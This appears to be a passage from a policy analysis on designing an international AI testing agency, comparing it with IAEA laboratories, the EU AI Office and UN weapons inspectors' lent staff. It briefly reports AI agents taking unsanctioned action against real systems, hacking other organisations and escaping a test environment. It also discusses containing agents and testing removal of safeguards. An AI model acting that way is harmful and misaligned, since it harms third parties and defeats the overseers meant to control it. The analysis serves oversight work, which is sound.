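Independent testing was expensive for the IAEA. In 2009 it began a project to replace the laboratory it had set up in a leased facility and used since the 1970s (IAEA, 2013). The project was the largest capital project in the agency's history, according to *Successful Completion of the Project for Enhancing Capabilities of Safeguards Analytical Services* (Kuno, Claude and colleagues, 2016). Builders finished an extension for environmental samples in 2011 and the new nuclear material laboratory in 2013. Staff moved into the laboratory over two years without interrupting the analysis of samples, and the project ended in December 2015.

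Most of the construction took place between 2011 and 2015. According to the IAEA, the time needed for plutonium analysis fell from 55 to 35 days, and for uranium analysis from 20 to 15. Capacity for nuclear material rose by more than half. The agency also reported that the number of particles it could examine per environmental sample rose from 5,000 to 60,000. But the project did much less to reduce the IAEA's reliance on national laboratories, because it still had to send most swipes to laboratories outside Seibersdorf.

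The IAEA gives two figures for the cost: "more than 80 million euro" on one page and €77.16 million in a more detailed account. Even the lower figure is nearly half of the €162 million regular budget for safeguards in 2023. The running costs are probably much smaller. In 1986 the Department of Safeguards spent about 7% of its budget on analytical services, and the same share of the 2023 budget would be roughly €11 million.

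Eighteen member states gave €56.08 million of the €77.16 million voluntarily, so the IAEA relied on governments' donations to reduce its dependence on their laboratories. At the ground-breaking for the new laboratory, the director general still needed about €22 million, a third of the IAEA's target at the time, and asked member states for donations of any size. A gift for a building is safer than an annual subsidy in one respect, because a donor who dislikes a finding cannot take the building back. But equipment ages, and the agency says it increasingly depends on voluntary contributions for strategic improvements to its capabilities.

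### The queue for environmental samples

The national laboratories have become a bottleneck. The number of environmental samples doubled from about 300 to 600 a year over the decade to 2024, according to Balsley and colleagues. The rise may have been less steep, because the IAEA's 2012 fact sheet already gave a figure of over 400. Either way, the network grew far more slowly, from 23 laboratories in 2018 to 25 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. By 2024 the average environmental sample took a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because the existing laboratories could not work through samples fast enough.

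The IAEA cannot order these laboratories to work faster, because governments nominate and pay for them. It has to ask for more capacity, and a laboratory that works at nominal cost earns little by agreeing. The IAEA can also recruit new laboratories, but each typically takes two to five years to qualify. It most needs laboratories that can analyse individual uranium particles or do bulk analysis, which measures the contents of a whole swipe.

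If inspectors collected another 100 environmental samples a year and Seibersdorf was already full, the network would need roughly five more laboratories, each handling 19 samples a year. The network has grown by three laboratories in the seven years since 2018. At that pace, recruiting five more would take nearly twelve years. The existing members could also take on more samples, and the IAEA has asked them to.

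The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That is about a seventh fewer than in 2023, although the total does not distinguish nuclear material from environmental samples. Lost access to sites in Iran may explain part of the fall. Even so, the agency does not seem to expect the pressure on laboratories to ease. In January 2026, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) listed more capacity for environmental samples, including new laboratories, among 17 top priorities that needed outside support.

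The network is better at handling surges in demand. The IAEA had a surge of samples in December 2015, just before the nuclear deal with Iran took effect, and Kuno and colleagues cite it as the kind of demand the network is prepared to handle. An AI agency would face similar peaks when several developers released models at once, and with a network it could avoid paying evaluators to sit idle between peaks.

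### How far the comparison with AI holds

IAEA inspectors take samples under agreements that bind the state, while most outside testers of AI models have only the developer's consent. The difference is smaller in practice, because a state can still refuse inspectors access that they have a legal right to. In 2003 ElBaradei told the Board that he would rather rely on cooperation than on legal rights, and appealed to Iran to permit sampling, according to the IAEA's record of the speech. In February 2026 Iran told the agency that "acts of aggression" and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (IAEA, 2026). For 2025 the agency could reach no conclusion about material that Iran had earlier declared at several facilities, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

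Still, refusing access breaks a rule when inspectors have a legal right to it. The European Union could tell the Board that Iran's agreement remained in force and that Iran could not suspend it. But a company that ends a voluntary testing agreement has broken no rule, and outsiders may never learn why it did so. An AI agency would therefore need a treaty or national laws behind it before it could report a refusal of access as a violation.

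Nuclear inspectors also take away something far less valuable than a model's weights. A few grams of uranium oxide are worth little to the plant's owner and would not help a thief build a plant, whereas a copy of a closed model's weights is the whole product. An agency could hardly expect a developer to let it send copies to 26 laboratories in 13 countries, some of them the developer's main rivals.

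The IAEA's method would work better with open-weight models than it does with uranium. Each IAEA kit has six to ten swipes, so the IAEA can send dust from the same place to more than one laboratory, but no two swipes are quite alike. Every laboratory could have an identical copy of an open model. An AI agency could also keep a copy indefinitely, as Seibersdorf archives its samples, and repeat a disputed test years later. With a closed model, it would have no archived copy to test if the developer changed or withdrew the product.

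Anonymity would be difficult even with open weights. An analyst who knew the world's enrichment plants well might sometimes guess where a dust sample came from, but a frontier model is much easier to recognise. Evaluators may be able to identify its developer by asking it, and people who work with such models know their style. An agency could disguise some of this by passing all queries through its own software, but only a few companies make frontier models, and evaluators follow their releases closely. An American institute would nearly always know that it was testing an American model. It might then go easy on a national champion, or be hard on a foreign one, and the agency would lack the IAEA's main protection against such bias.

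The agency could still use some weaker protections. It could remove the model's name from transcripts before anyone scored them. It could also imitate the IAEA's control swipes by sending laboratories a model with a planted flaw, though a skilled team might well notice that the model was not a real product.

Even if every laboratory were honest, AI test results would be harder to compare than measurements of nuclear material. The percentage of uranium in a sample has one correct value, and laboratories can calibrate their instruments against certified reference materials. If two laboratories disagree, the IAEA can give both a sample of known composition and see which is wrong. An AI agency would have no reference model with a known best score to settle a dispute over how well each laboratory had elicited a model's capabilities.

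Delay is another problem, because newer models soon replace the one waiting to be tested, whereas the uranium on a swipe stays the same in a queue. An extra month would stretch a 42-day evaluation to 72 days, past Amodei's 60-day wait. If laboratories took two to five years to qualify, as they do for the IAEA, developers would release and replace several generations of models in that time.

In 1986 Deron and Wenzel acknowledged that transport delays prevented laboratory analysis from detecting a sudden diversion of plutonium in time. IAEA inspectors therefore also used portable instruments, which were less precise but gave results on the spot. An AI agency could similarly run a quick screen before release and a full evaluation afterwards or during a waiting period.

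The IAEA analyses some material where it is held, and that material is the nearest nuclear equivalent of a closed AI model. The agency and the Japanese authorities jointly run a laboratory at Rokkasho in Japan, at a plant built to reprocess spent nuclear fuel. In 2012 the laboratory handled about 80 samples a year, and the IAEA expected it to be able to handle 350 once the plant was fully running. At enrichment plants, inspectors can use a system called COMPUCEA to measure uranium samples on site, which the IAEA says avoids the difficulties of shipping them.

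An AI agency could likewise put its own staff, tests and scoring software inside a developer's secure site, so that the model's weights never left. It would control the testing tools but not the building or the model, and it would need the host's consent. Deron and Wenzel expected that the states concerned would have to accept laboratories at nuclear plants. An AI developer could refuse to host the agency's testing unless its government had signed something like a safeguards agreement.

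## An agency laboratory with its own staff and computers

An agency with a full laboratory would carry out every step of an evaluation itself, from writing the tasks to scoring the results. The IAEA does this at Seibersdorf for part of its work, but its inspectors have a legal right to collect samples. Without a similar right of access, an AI agency could have a fully staffed and equipped laboratory but no closed models to test.

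### What the laboratory would contain

Most of the work would need specialists. Some would write tasks and keep them secret, and others would work on elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities), run the computers or guard the site. The laboratory would also need people who know enough biology or hacking to judge whether a model's answer would work. The staff would use a library of unpublished tasks, simulated networks for AI agents to attack, and software that records everything an agent does.

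The simulated networks would have to contain the agents being tested. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. If an agent escaped from an international laboratory and broke into a hospital's computers, the agency would have to explain itself to a member state. Some of the agency's engineers would probably work only on containment.

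Testing requires far fewer chips than training. A hypothetical open model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold it and leave some room for the calculations. Together, those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

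The laboratory would also want to retrain models, for example to find out how easily someone could remove their safeguards. Retraining every weight by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so the same model would need 200 chips, which would cost $6.25 million at the 2025 price. Methods that adjust only a small part of the model need much less memory. Servers, cabling, cooling and electricity would cost extra.

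When those 200 chips were not being used to retrain a model, they could run twelve copies of it. If each copy handled 20 runs at once and each run lasted two hours, the 10,000 runs in the earlier cost example would take three and a half days. The more thorough version, with 59 attempts at each task, would take about 20 days, longer than the 14 days that the earlier timetable allows for running the tests. A cluster of this size could handle ordinary evaluations of one model at a time, but the agency would need more capacity to test several at once.

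### Four places to run a model

The agency could run models on its own machines, on rented ones, at the developer's site, or over the internet through the developer's interface. In all four cases its own staff would write the tasks and score the results, so it would control the test design, but its control over the infrastructure would vary a lot.

| Variant | What the agency controls | What others can withdraw |
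|---|---|---|
| Owned cluster | Machines, records, number of attempts, stored copies of open models | Electricity, spare parts, new chips |
| Rented cloud capacity | Test software, stored copies, as many attempts as it can pay for | The account and the machines |
| Secure room at the developer's site | Its own staff, tasks and scoring software | Entry to the building, the machines, the model |
| Remote access through the developer's interface | Questions and scoring | The access key, the query allowance, the version of the model |

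An owned cluster gives the agency the most control but takes the longest to set up, since the agency has to find a site, secure it and buy the machines. Its size is also fixed, so the agency would pay for idle chips in quiet months and run short of computing power in busy ones.

Renting solves both problems, and the agency could begin testing open models within weeks. But the largest cloud companies are not neutral, since Google develops frontier models and Amazon and Microsoft have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI. All three are American, and the EU now regards its deep reliance on such companies as a systemic vulnerability, according to ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

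Member states could lend public computers instead. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the EU aims to open its AI Factories, which are publicly funded computing centres, to people who want to test frontier models for use in cyber defence. A government could take back its machines after an unwelcome finding, but an agency that borrowed from several governments would depend less on any one of them.

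A secure room at the developer's site is the most promising variant for closed models, because the weights never leave the site. The agency could keep its scoring methods private by bringing its own server and connecting it to the developer's machines, though the model would still have to receive the tasks. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier companies.

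The rules for such an arrangement are still unsettled. In November 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models, invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. The Commission's *Call for participants* lists open questions, including how long evaluators should stay, whether they should see training data and incident records, who resolves disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact their report. An agency would need written answers before its staff moved in, because its control over the tests would be worth much less if the company could decide afterwards what information its staff could take out.

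Remote access is the cheapest option and the quickest to arrange, but the easiest to lose, as foreign users of Fable 5 discovered in June. The developer can also recognise the agency's account and could, in principle, give the agency a more cautious version of the model than customers get. The agency could check for this by buying access under another name and comparing the answers, but only once the model was on sale.

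### What computers can and cannot provide

To test an open model, the agency needs only computers and staff. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). An agency with a suitable cluster could have downloaded them that day, tried to remove the safeguards, and published what it found without asking Moonshot or the Chinese government.

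Testing the safeguards on open models would be valuable work for an agency laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe these safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and want developers to test how dangerous a model becomes when someone deliberately retrains it for harm. They consider careful filtering of the training data the hardest safeguard to remove after release. If a developer claimed that its model was safe to publish because it had filtered the data, the laboratory could test that claim by trying to retrain the missing knowledge into the model.

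But a laboratory that tested only open models would give late warnings. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If a closed model became able to break into well-defended networks in January, the laboratory might first see that ability in an open model between April and the following January. A full evaluation would add six weeks. By the time the institution that the leaders proposed in September convened states, anyone would already be able to download a model with that ability.

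To test closed models, the agency would need either a legal right of access or the developer's consent, however many chips it owned. Consent can be enough. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos when the AI Office could not yet compel anyone to provide it. But Anthropic chose when to make the offer and to whom.

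Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Of these, only the EU imposes a binding duty on model developers concerning evaluation. Almost none of the evaluation bodies in the study had the power to act on their findings.

### The EU AI Office as a working case

The EU AI Office is the nearest thing to an international AI agency with a laboratory. It acts for 27 countries, answers to none of their governments individually, and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, request access to models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. If a company does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

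The Office's staff is small for that job. Before the powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, of whom over 40 worked in the AI safety unit. Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for late July. ABC News reported at the end of July that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would have brought the safety unit to nearly 80 if they had all joined it. But *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing The New York Times, still put the unit at about 40 in October. The new people may have gone to other units or not yet arrived. AISI, by comparison, has more than 100 technical staff.

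The Office has hired contractors for much of the technical work. Its €9.08 million tender had six lots, five of which cover particular risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The total is less than two months of AISI's budget. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, lists the lot for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks at €1.8 million and the one for cyberattacks at €2 million.

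FAR.AI, a research organisation, leads the EU AI Act consortium on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk. It will supply threat models, tests and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. One partner, SecureBio (2026), announced its role in February and had already won a similar contract from the American institute.

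The consultancy Capgemini leads a consortium on cyber risks with Wavestone, another consultancy, and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. The consortium will build evaluation tools and carry out assessments on demand, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. Woollacott reported the consortium's selection on 10 November, more than three months after the Office gained its powers.

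The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors to develop evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Developers should therefore find it harder to train their models on the test tasks, and the Office should be able to keep using the tools after a contract ends. But the Office's staff will need to understand the tools well enough to notice when a contractor has used them badly.

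The Commission also plans to fund an "EU evaluation capacity", which must cover cybersecurity and which it expects to be operational in 2027. Its action plan describes this as a European option for third-party evaluation that would help developers meet their obligations, so it would not be a laboratory for the AI Office. The Office would benefit indirectly, because developers have to pass on any reports they receive from outside evaluators. The Commission wants this capacity mainly because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It has promised a call for applicants but has not said how much money it will provide.

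So far the Office's known enforcement work has been to ask for documents. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concerned incidents over the summer in which the companies' AI agents hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these cases as the first test of the rules. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

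The Office does not appear to have published a test of any model, though it may have run some in confidence. It has also had little time. On the timetable given earlier, a full evaluation with nothing agreed in advance takes 110 days, so one that began on 2 August would have ended around 20 November. The Office also has a legal reason to start by requesting documents. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model to check compliance when the documents it has requested are insufficient, or to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole.

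The summer's incidents exposed a gap in those powers. OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, and Uuk noted that the Act generally exempts testing before release. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the escape. An international agency would want its founding treaty to cover models that a developer is still testing or using only internally, since some of the most serious incidents may happen before release.

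Martino Lena also points out that the Office still judges companies partly by criteria they set themselves, including what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible. With a laboratory, the Office could also challenge these choices by continuing a test after the company had stopped and seeing whether the result changed.

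The AI Office has a legal right to test models but few people to do it, while AISI has the people but relies on developers' consent. A new agency would start without the legal right or the staff. It would also lack the EU's main leverage, which is the power to close a large market to a company, so its right of access would have to come from the laws of its member states.

### Is the laboratory worth building?

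The main argument for an agency laboratory is that no state or company could shut it down. The European Commission evidently takes this danger seriously, since it wants contingency measures in case a company or foreign government withdraws access to a model. A laboratory with its own cluster could keep testing open models during such a dispute, but it could test closed models only if it already held their weights. Member states could also cut its budget, though a treaty that fixed their contributions for several years would make this harder.

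A permanent laboratory could also keep its methods constant. Suppose one contractor reports that a model completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and another reports 45% for a rival model. The agency cannot tell whether the second model is more capable or the second contractor is better at drawing out a model's abilities. If the same team tested both models with the same settings, the difference would be much stronger evidence about their capabilities. When a test became too easy, the laboratory could run its replacement on the open models it had stored, to compare new results with old ones. But a team that never changes its methods may keep missing the same things. The agency could guard against this by paying outsiders to repeat some of its evaluations.

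The agency's own staff would have one employer, whereas a contractor with several government clients has reasons not to offend any of them. SecureBio, for example, has contracts with both Brussels and Washington, though there is nothing improper about that. The agency's staff might still hope to work for a developer later. The Commission has raised the possibility of cooling-off periods and regular rotation for embedded evaluators. An agency could adopt both, although a long ban on joining AI companies would put off some of the people it most needed to hire.

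Recruitment would be hard because AI developers can pay several times as much. Staffing and budget constraints have already hampered enforcement of the AI Act, according to Uuk's summary. AISI has built a strong team on public-sector pay, but mostly from people already in Britain. Many international organisations can offer salaries free of national income tax, which might persuade some specialists to move. An agency could probably recruit a small team of very good people, but filling 90 posts would be much harder.

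Ageing equipment is a weaker objection. Replacing 200 chips every four years would cost about $1.6 million a year at the 2025 price, roughly as much as employing five people at the rates used earlier. Old chips run models more slowly but still produce usable results. A more serious problem is that models may become too large for the cluster. A model with ten trillion weights would need about 160 chips for a single copy, and the laboratory would have to rent extra capacity to test it properly.

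Security is a much better reason for doubt. A laboratory that held closed weights from several developers would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and a single theft would probably end the developers' cooperation. The agency could avoid this by storing only open weights and testing closed models on the developers' premises. It would then only need to protect its secret tasks and unpublished findings and keep the AI agents contained. But it would again need the developer's cooperation for every closed model, so the safer laboratory would not be fully independent.

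A laboratory also would not persuade governments to share classified knowledge with an international staff. This matters less for cyberattacks and loss of control, because much of the relevant expertise is public. For weapons, the agency could run the tests itself, remove the model's name from the answers, and ask security-cleared experts in several countries to score them. Large disagreements between the experts would be a warning sign, but the agency could not check the scores itself, so it would still depend on states in this area.

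The host government would control visas for the laboratory's staff, its building permits and its electricity supply. The location could also determine which chips the laboratory could buy, since the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones. A headquarters agreement could guarantee entry for staff and protect the site from searches. The agency could also choose a host with no frontier developer to protect, such as one of the countries that Schwab and colleagues studied, but that government would have little influence over a developer that refused to cooperate.

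A second site in another country would give better protection against a hostile host, but it would add about $155 million in set-up costs if it were as secure as the first. A smaller technical core, which would mainly assign and check tests that others run, would be cheaper to duplicate.

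## Experts lent by governments

If an agency could not hire enough specialists, it could borrow them from governments. The UN used hundreds of borrowed staff in the 1990s, most controversially as weapons inspectors in Iraq. It then decided to phase most of them out. The IAEA still borrows experts, but mainly to improve its tools.

### How a loan works

The agency normally describes a job and asks governments for candidates. Each government decides whom to offer, so the agency can choose only from those people. If the work involves secret information, the home government also grants the security clearance and can revoke it. *G-77 seeks to phase out "gratis personnel" as soon as possible*, published by the Group of 77, the main coalition of developing countries at the UN, reports UN spokesman Fred Eckhard as saying that governments paid the salaries of lent staff and the UN supplied offices,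 photocopiers and basic support. The loan ends when the term runs out or the government wants its expert back, and an expert still on a ministry's payroll can hardly refuse to return.

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. Most lent staff in the 1990s fell outside this rule, as Pakistan's delegate complained in a debate recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997). They did not answer to the Secretary-General, although some supervised UN employees who did. Extending Article 100 to lent staff would help only partly, because an expert who will return to her ministry in two years knows without being instructed which findings would be unwelcome there.

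When their term ends, lent experts leave the agency and take their knowledge back to the government that lent them. The American delegate considered this a benefit, because lent staff took home insight into how the UN worked. Cuba's delegate accused some states of using lent staff to infiltrate the Secretariat and obtain sensitive information. At an AI agency, a returning expert might know the secret test tasks and the weaknesses of a foreign company's unreleased model.

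### The IAEA's cost-free experts

The IAEA calls the specialists it borrows "cost-free experts". They come through national support programmes, which also give its safeguards department money, equipment and places to test new instruments. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* lists 24 active programmes, run by 23 states and the European Commission. The states include China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa as well as the United States and its allies. The IAEA tells governments that placing an expert with it also builds their own skills.

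In the IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2012–2013*, the safeguards department expected to keep relying mainly on national programmes for the technology, money and expertise for its development work. But the agency keeps the design authority, because the department decides what that work should be. It publishes a plan every two years, and an IAEA officer manages each task with help from a contact in the national programme.

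The regular budget pays for inspections. A government that recalled its expert might delay a new camera or a piece of software, but inspectors could still visit its plants the following week. This division of work keeps most lent experts away from the decisions that a government would most want to influence, although someone who helps build an instrument may learn how to defeat it.

Lent experts are also harder for member states to track. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) defines regular staff as people whom the agency recruited by its standard procedures, pays from the regular budget and employs for at least a year. An expert paid by a government does not fit that definition, so a count of regular staff by nationality would understate the influence of a country that lends many people. An AI agency should publish the nationalities of both its regular staff and its lent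 experts, with a separate count for each group.

Donor support can also be unpredictable. In January 2026 the IAEA described a new effort to get donors to commit to sustained funding in areas such as training and laboratories. It is also considering a fund for contributions from private companies. An AI agency would have to be much more careful about such contributions, because the companies best able to make them would be the ones it tested.

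### Lent inspectors in Iraq

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) shows how quickly an agency can start work with lent staff. The Security Council created it in 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Its first inspection team was in Iraq within two months, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by its successor, UNMOVIC. Governments supplied and paid almost all the headquarters staff and inspectors. Ewen Buchanan recalled in an oral history held by the United Nations that UN funds paid only for support staff. Governments also provided much of the equipment, including French gas masks, British computers and German helicopters.

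UNSCOM had little choice but to borrow staff, since it began without an approved budget. The arrangement worked well at first because many countries sent their best people, but later they tended to send less experienced ones. UNSCOM often could not get the same inspector back for a second visit, so newcomers spent much of their time learning about sites and people their predecessors already knew. Chief inspectors had three days of training before a mission, and everybody else learned on the job. A small core of experts stayed on and provided some continuity.

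The close involvement of a few governments also damaged UNSCOM's reputation. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services, and that this had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. It said it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept coded Iraqi radio messages. The administration passed on the portion relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. It also argued that UN resolutions called for such help, and blamed Iraq for using the same organisations to guard its weapons and its leaders.

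UNSCOM depended on a few governments for staff, equipment and intelligence, so it could not easily prove its independence. But this evidence does not show that lent inspectors in general were spies. Washington confirmed only the part about equipment and intercepted messages, and a UN employment contract would not have stopped the United States from keeping what its equipment picked up. Iraq also had its own reasons for wanting the inspectors gone.

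A panel that the Security Council asked to review the inspections recommended changes on all three points: limits on cost-free staff, independent purchasing of equipment, and a one-way relationship in which intelligence services would give inspectors information and get none back (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*).

### UNMOVIC's different rules

In December 1999 the UN Security Council passed resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The resolution required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, drawn from as many countries as possible. UNMOVIC's organisational plan, published the following April (United Nations, 2000), allowed cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with the chairman's express approval. In practice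 UNMOVIC borrowed a few specialists, such as medical and communications staff.

UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected Iraq for banned weapons, kept a small headquarters and a long list of trained experts whom it hired on short UN contracts when it needed them. By late 2000 it had 43 core staff from 20 countries (UNMOVIC, 2000). It eventually had 60 staff at headquarters and 383 experts on the list, on a budget of about $12 million a year, according to Trevor Findlay's *Looking Back* (Arms Control Association). Every inspector had several weeks of training.

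UNMOVIC lost some experience in the change. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those who remained had to compete for the new jobs. UNMOVIC also had an unusually long time to rebuild, because Iraq kept inspectors out until late 2002. An AI agency could not safely pause its work for that long.

Once in Iraq, UNMOVIC's inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites in 111 days, and Iraq did not block entry to any of them. American and British forces were gathering nearby, so the access can't be credited to the contracts. UNMOVIC's findings are better evidence of its independence, because they contradicted American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories while the United States was preparing for war. A longer American-led search after the invasion did not overturn UNMOVIC's conclusions.

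UNMOVIC concluded that fixed-term contracts were better than borrowing staff from governments, because people suspected that lent staff were loyal first to their own governments. It was judging its own system, so it was probably somewhat biased in favour of contracts. But it also acknowledged that contracts could not fix the shortage of people who had actually produced chemical or biological weapons, or the fact that they came from very few countries.

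### Why the UN phased out most free staff

Other parts of the UN also used lent staff. On 31 October 1996 the UN had 442 lent staff outside its traditional schemes for interns, junior experts and technical cooperation. UNSCOM had 112 of them, from 16 countries. Another 141, mainly military officers, worked on peacekeeping, and 87 worked for the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

Developing countries objected that using staff lent for free favoured governments rich enough to lend them. Tanzania's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, pointed out that only one of 63 lent posts at the tribunals had gone to a citizen of the group's 132 members. In peacekeeping, members of the group held 32 of 125 lent posts, although developing countries had supplied thousands of the troops. Pakistan's delegate added that some governments, when asked to nominate people for ordinary UN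 jobs, had said they would rather lend them. He thought this raised serious questions about their motives. Japan, a wealthy country, also expressed concern in the UN General Assembly about the organisation's international character.

The United States defended the loans as a cheap source of skills that the UN lacked, and feared that ordinary recruitment would fill the posts too late. The European Union cited the tribunals, where prosecutors could not have achieved their early results without investigators and lawyers on loan. Defenders and critics of the loans both had a point, because the UN had taken on work without budgeting for the people to do it, and governments gained influence by lending them.

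In September 1997 the member states agreed without a vote to restrict the practice. Under the UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), the UN may not seek free staff to save money. It may accept them for very specialised work that nobody in the organisation can do, or as urgent temporary help with a new task while members settle its budget. Lent staff must have the same obligations as employees, and the UN must tell all member states when it needs such people. When the committee approved the text, the European Union said it was worried that the change might disrupt UNSCOM (United Nations, 1997).

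After the UN agreed to end the loans, phasing them out was slow. Its report *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) counted 204 lent staff that November, 130 of them in peacekeeping, and warned that withdrawing them suddenly would seriously endanger the peacekeeping department's work. The earlier count was 442, but the actual fall was smaller than these figures suggest, because the new count left out UNSCOM and the UN was moving some humanitarian staff into a traditional category. The Secretary-General wanted until the end of 1999 to complete the phase-out. A lending government could have caused the same disruption at any time by calling its officers home.

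### How many AI experts could governments lend?

If AISI, the EU AI Office's safety unit and the American institute each lent a tenth of their specialists, an agency would get about ten people from Britain, four from the EU and at most five from the United States. Together they would fill less than two-thirds of the 30 evaluators' posts in the earlier cost example. Other governments could add a few, and China presumably has specialists too. But the institutes would lose people they need for testing at home.

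Those governments also have developers to protect. If the agency barred experts from assessing any company based in the country that lent them, 14 of the 19 could still test a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, enough for one team of eight. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and an American owner, so the rule would exclude both the British and the American experts from testing its models, leaving the four from the EU, or half a team.

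A strict rule would not remove every conflict of interest either. An expert from a country with its own leading AI developer might want a foreign rival's model to do badly. The agency would also have to consider experts' former employers, shareholdings and job offers. An expert hoping to join a developer, for example, could be influenced more by that hope than by nationality.

Borrowed experts might not be free to use everything they know. A tester who had found a weakness in a model under a confidentiality agreement could not simply tell the agency about it, and secrecy laws would still bind her during the loan. She could bring general skills, such as how to keep an agent from failing because of a broken tool, but perhaps not her institute's best tasks or its results on the model she was testing. If she had been testing Fable 5 during the American restrictions in June, she might have been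 unable to discuss it with a colleague working beside her.

For weapons tests, this restriction could weaken the main reason for borrowing experts with security clearances. An expert might be able to say that a model's instructions would work but not why, and the agency would have weak grounds for delaying a product if it could not explain the verdict to the developer.

### What the agency would gain

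Speed is the best reason to borrow experts. UNSCOM had inspectors in the field within two months, while UNMOVIC took about eight months from its organisational plan to reach 43 core staff. If governments had already agreed on terms and vetted people, a new AI agency could perhaps assemble a team in weeks. The team could start by testing an open model, without waiting for a secure site or a pension scheme.

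Lent experts would also have recent experience. The United States made this argument about serving military officers in 1997, and it is stronger for AI, where methods for drawing out a model's abilities change within months. Someone who tested a frontier model last month may be more useful than a permanent employee who last did so two years ago.

The cost of supporting lent staff would reduce the agency's savings. Borrowing thirty evaluators at $300,000 each would save $9 million in salaries and overheads before support costs. The UN's standard charge for such support was 13%, which would be about $1.2 million here. But Pakistan's delegate reported that the UN was actually bearing 33% of the cost of its lent military officers, and at that rate the agency would pay $3 million. The net saving would be $6–8 million, or roughly a tenth of the $62.5 million yearly cost in the earlier example.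 The agency would still have to pay for its core staff, secure site and computing.

### Rules that would make loans safer

Employing lent experts on agency contracts would do the most to protect them from their governments. The home institute could grant an expert unpaid leave and promise to take her back at the same grade, while the agency paid her and directed her work. Her government could then not stop her salary or order her home, though it could still withdraw her clearance or later pass her over for promotion. If the agency paid her from its own budget, it would lose most of the saving from borrowing staff. Governments could preserve that saving by paying into a common fund, which would not tie any government's money to one person.

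If a newcomer needs three months to learn the agency's methods, that takes up half of a six-month loan but only an eighth of a two-year one. Two years seems a reasonable compromise, with staggered departures so that a whole team never leaves together. The agency should own the task files, logs and scoring notes, and make each expert hand them over before leaving. It could also forbid experts to take documents home, though they would still remember what they had seen.

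Nationality quotas would make it harder for a few states to dominate. UNMOVIC found that mixed teams brought useful differences of view and prevented Iraq from accusing every team of a hidden agenda. But if no government could supply more than a quarter of the lent experts, an AI agency could accept ten from Britain only if it borrowed thirty from elsewhere. Quotas would therefore require money for training, and to pay salaries where a government could not afford to lend staff. Otherwise, posts would stay empty or go to people who could not do the work.

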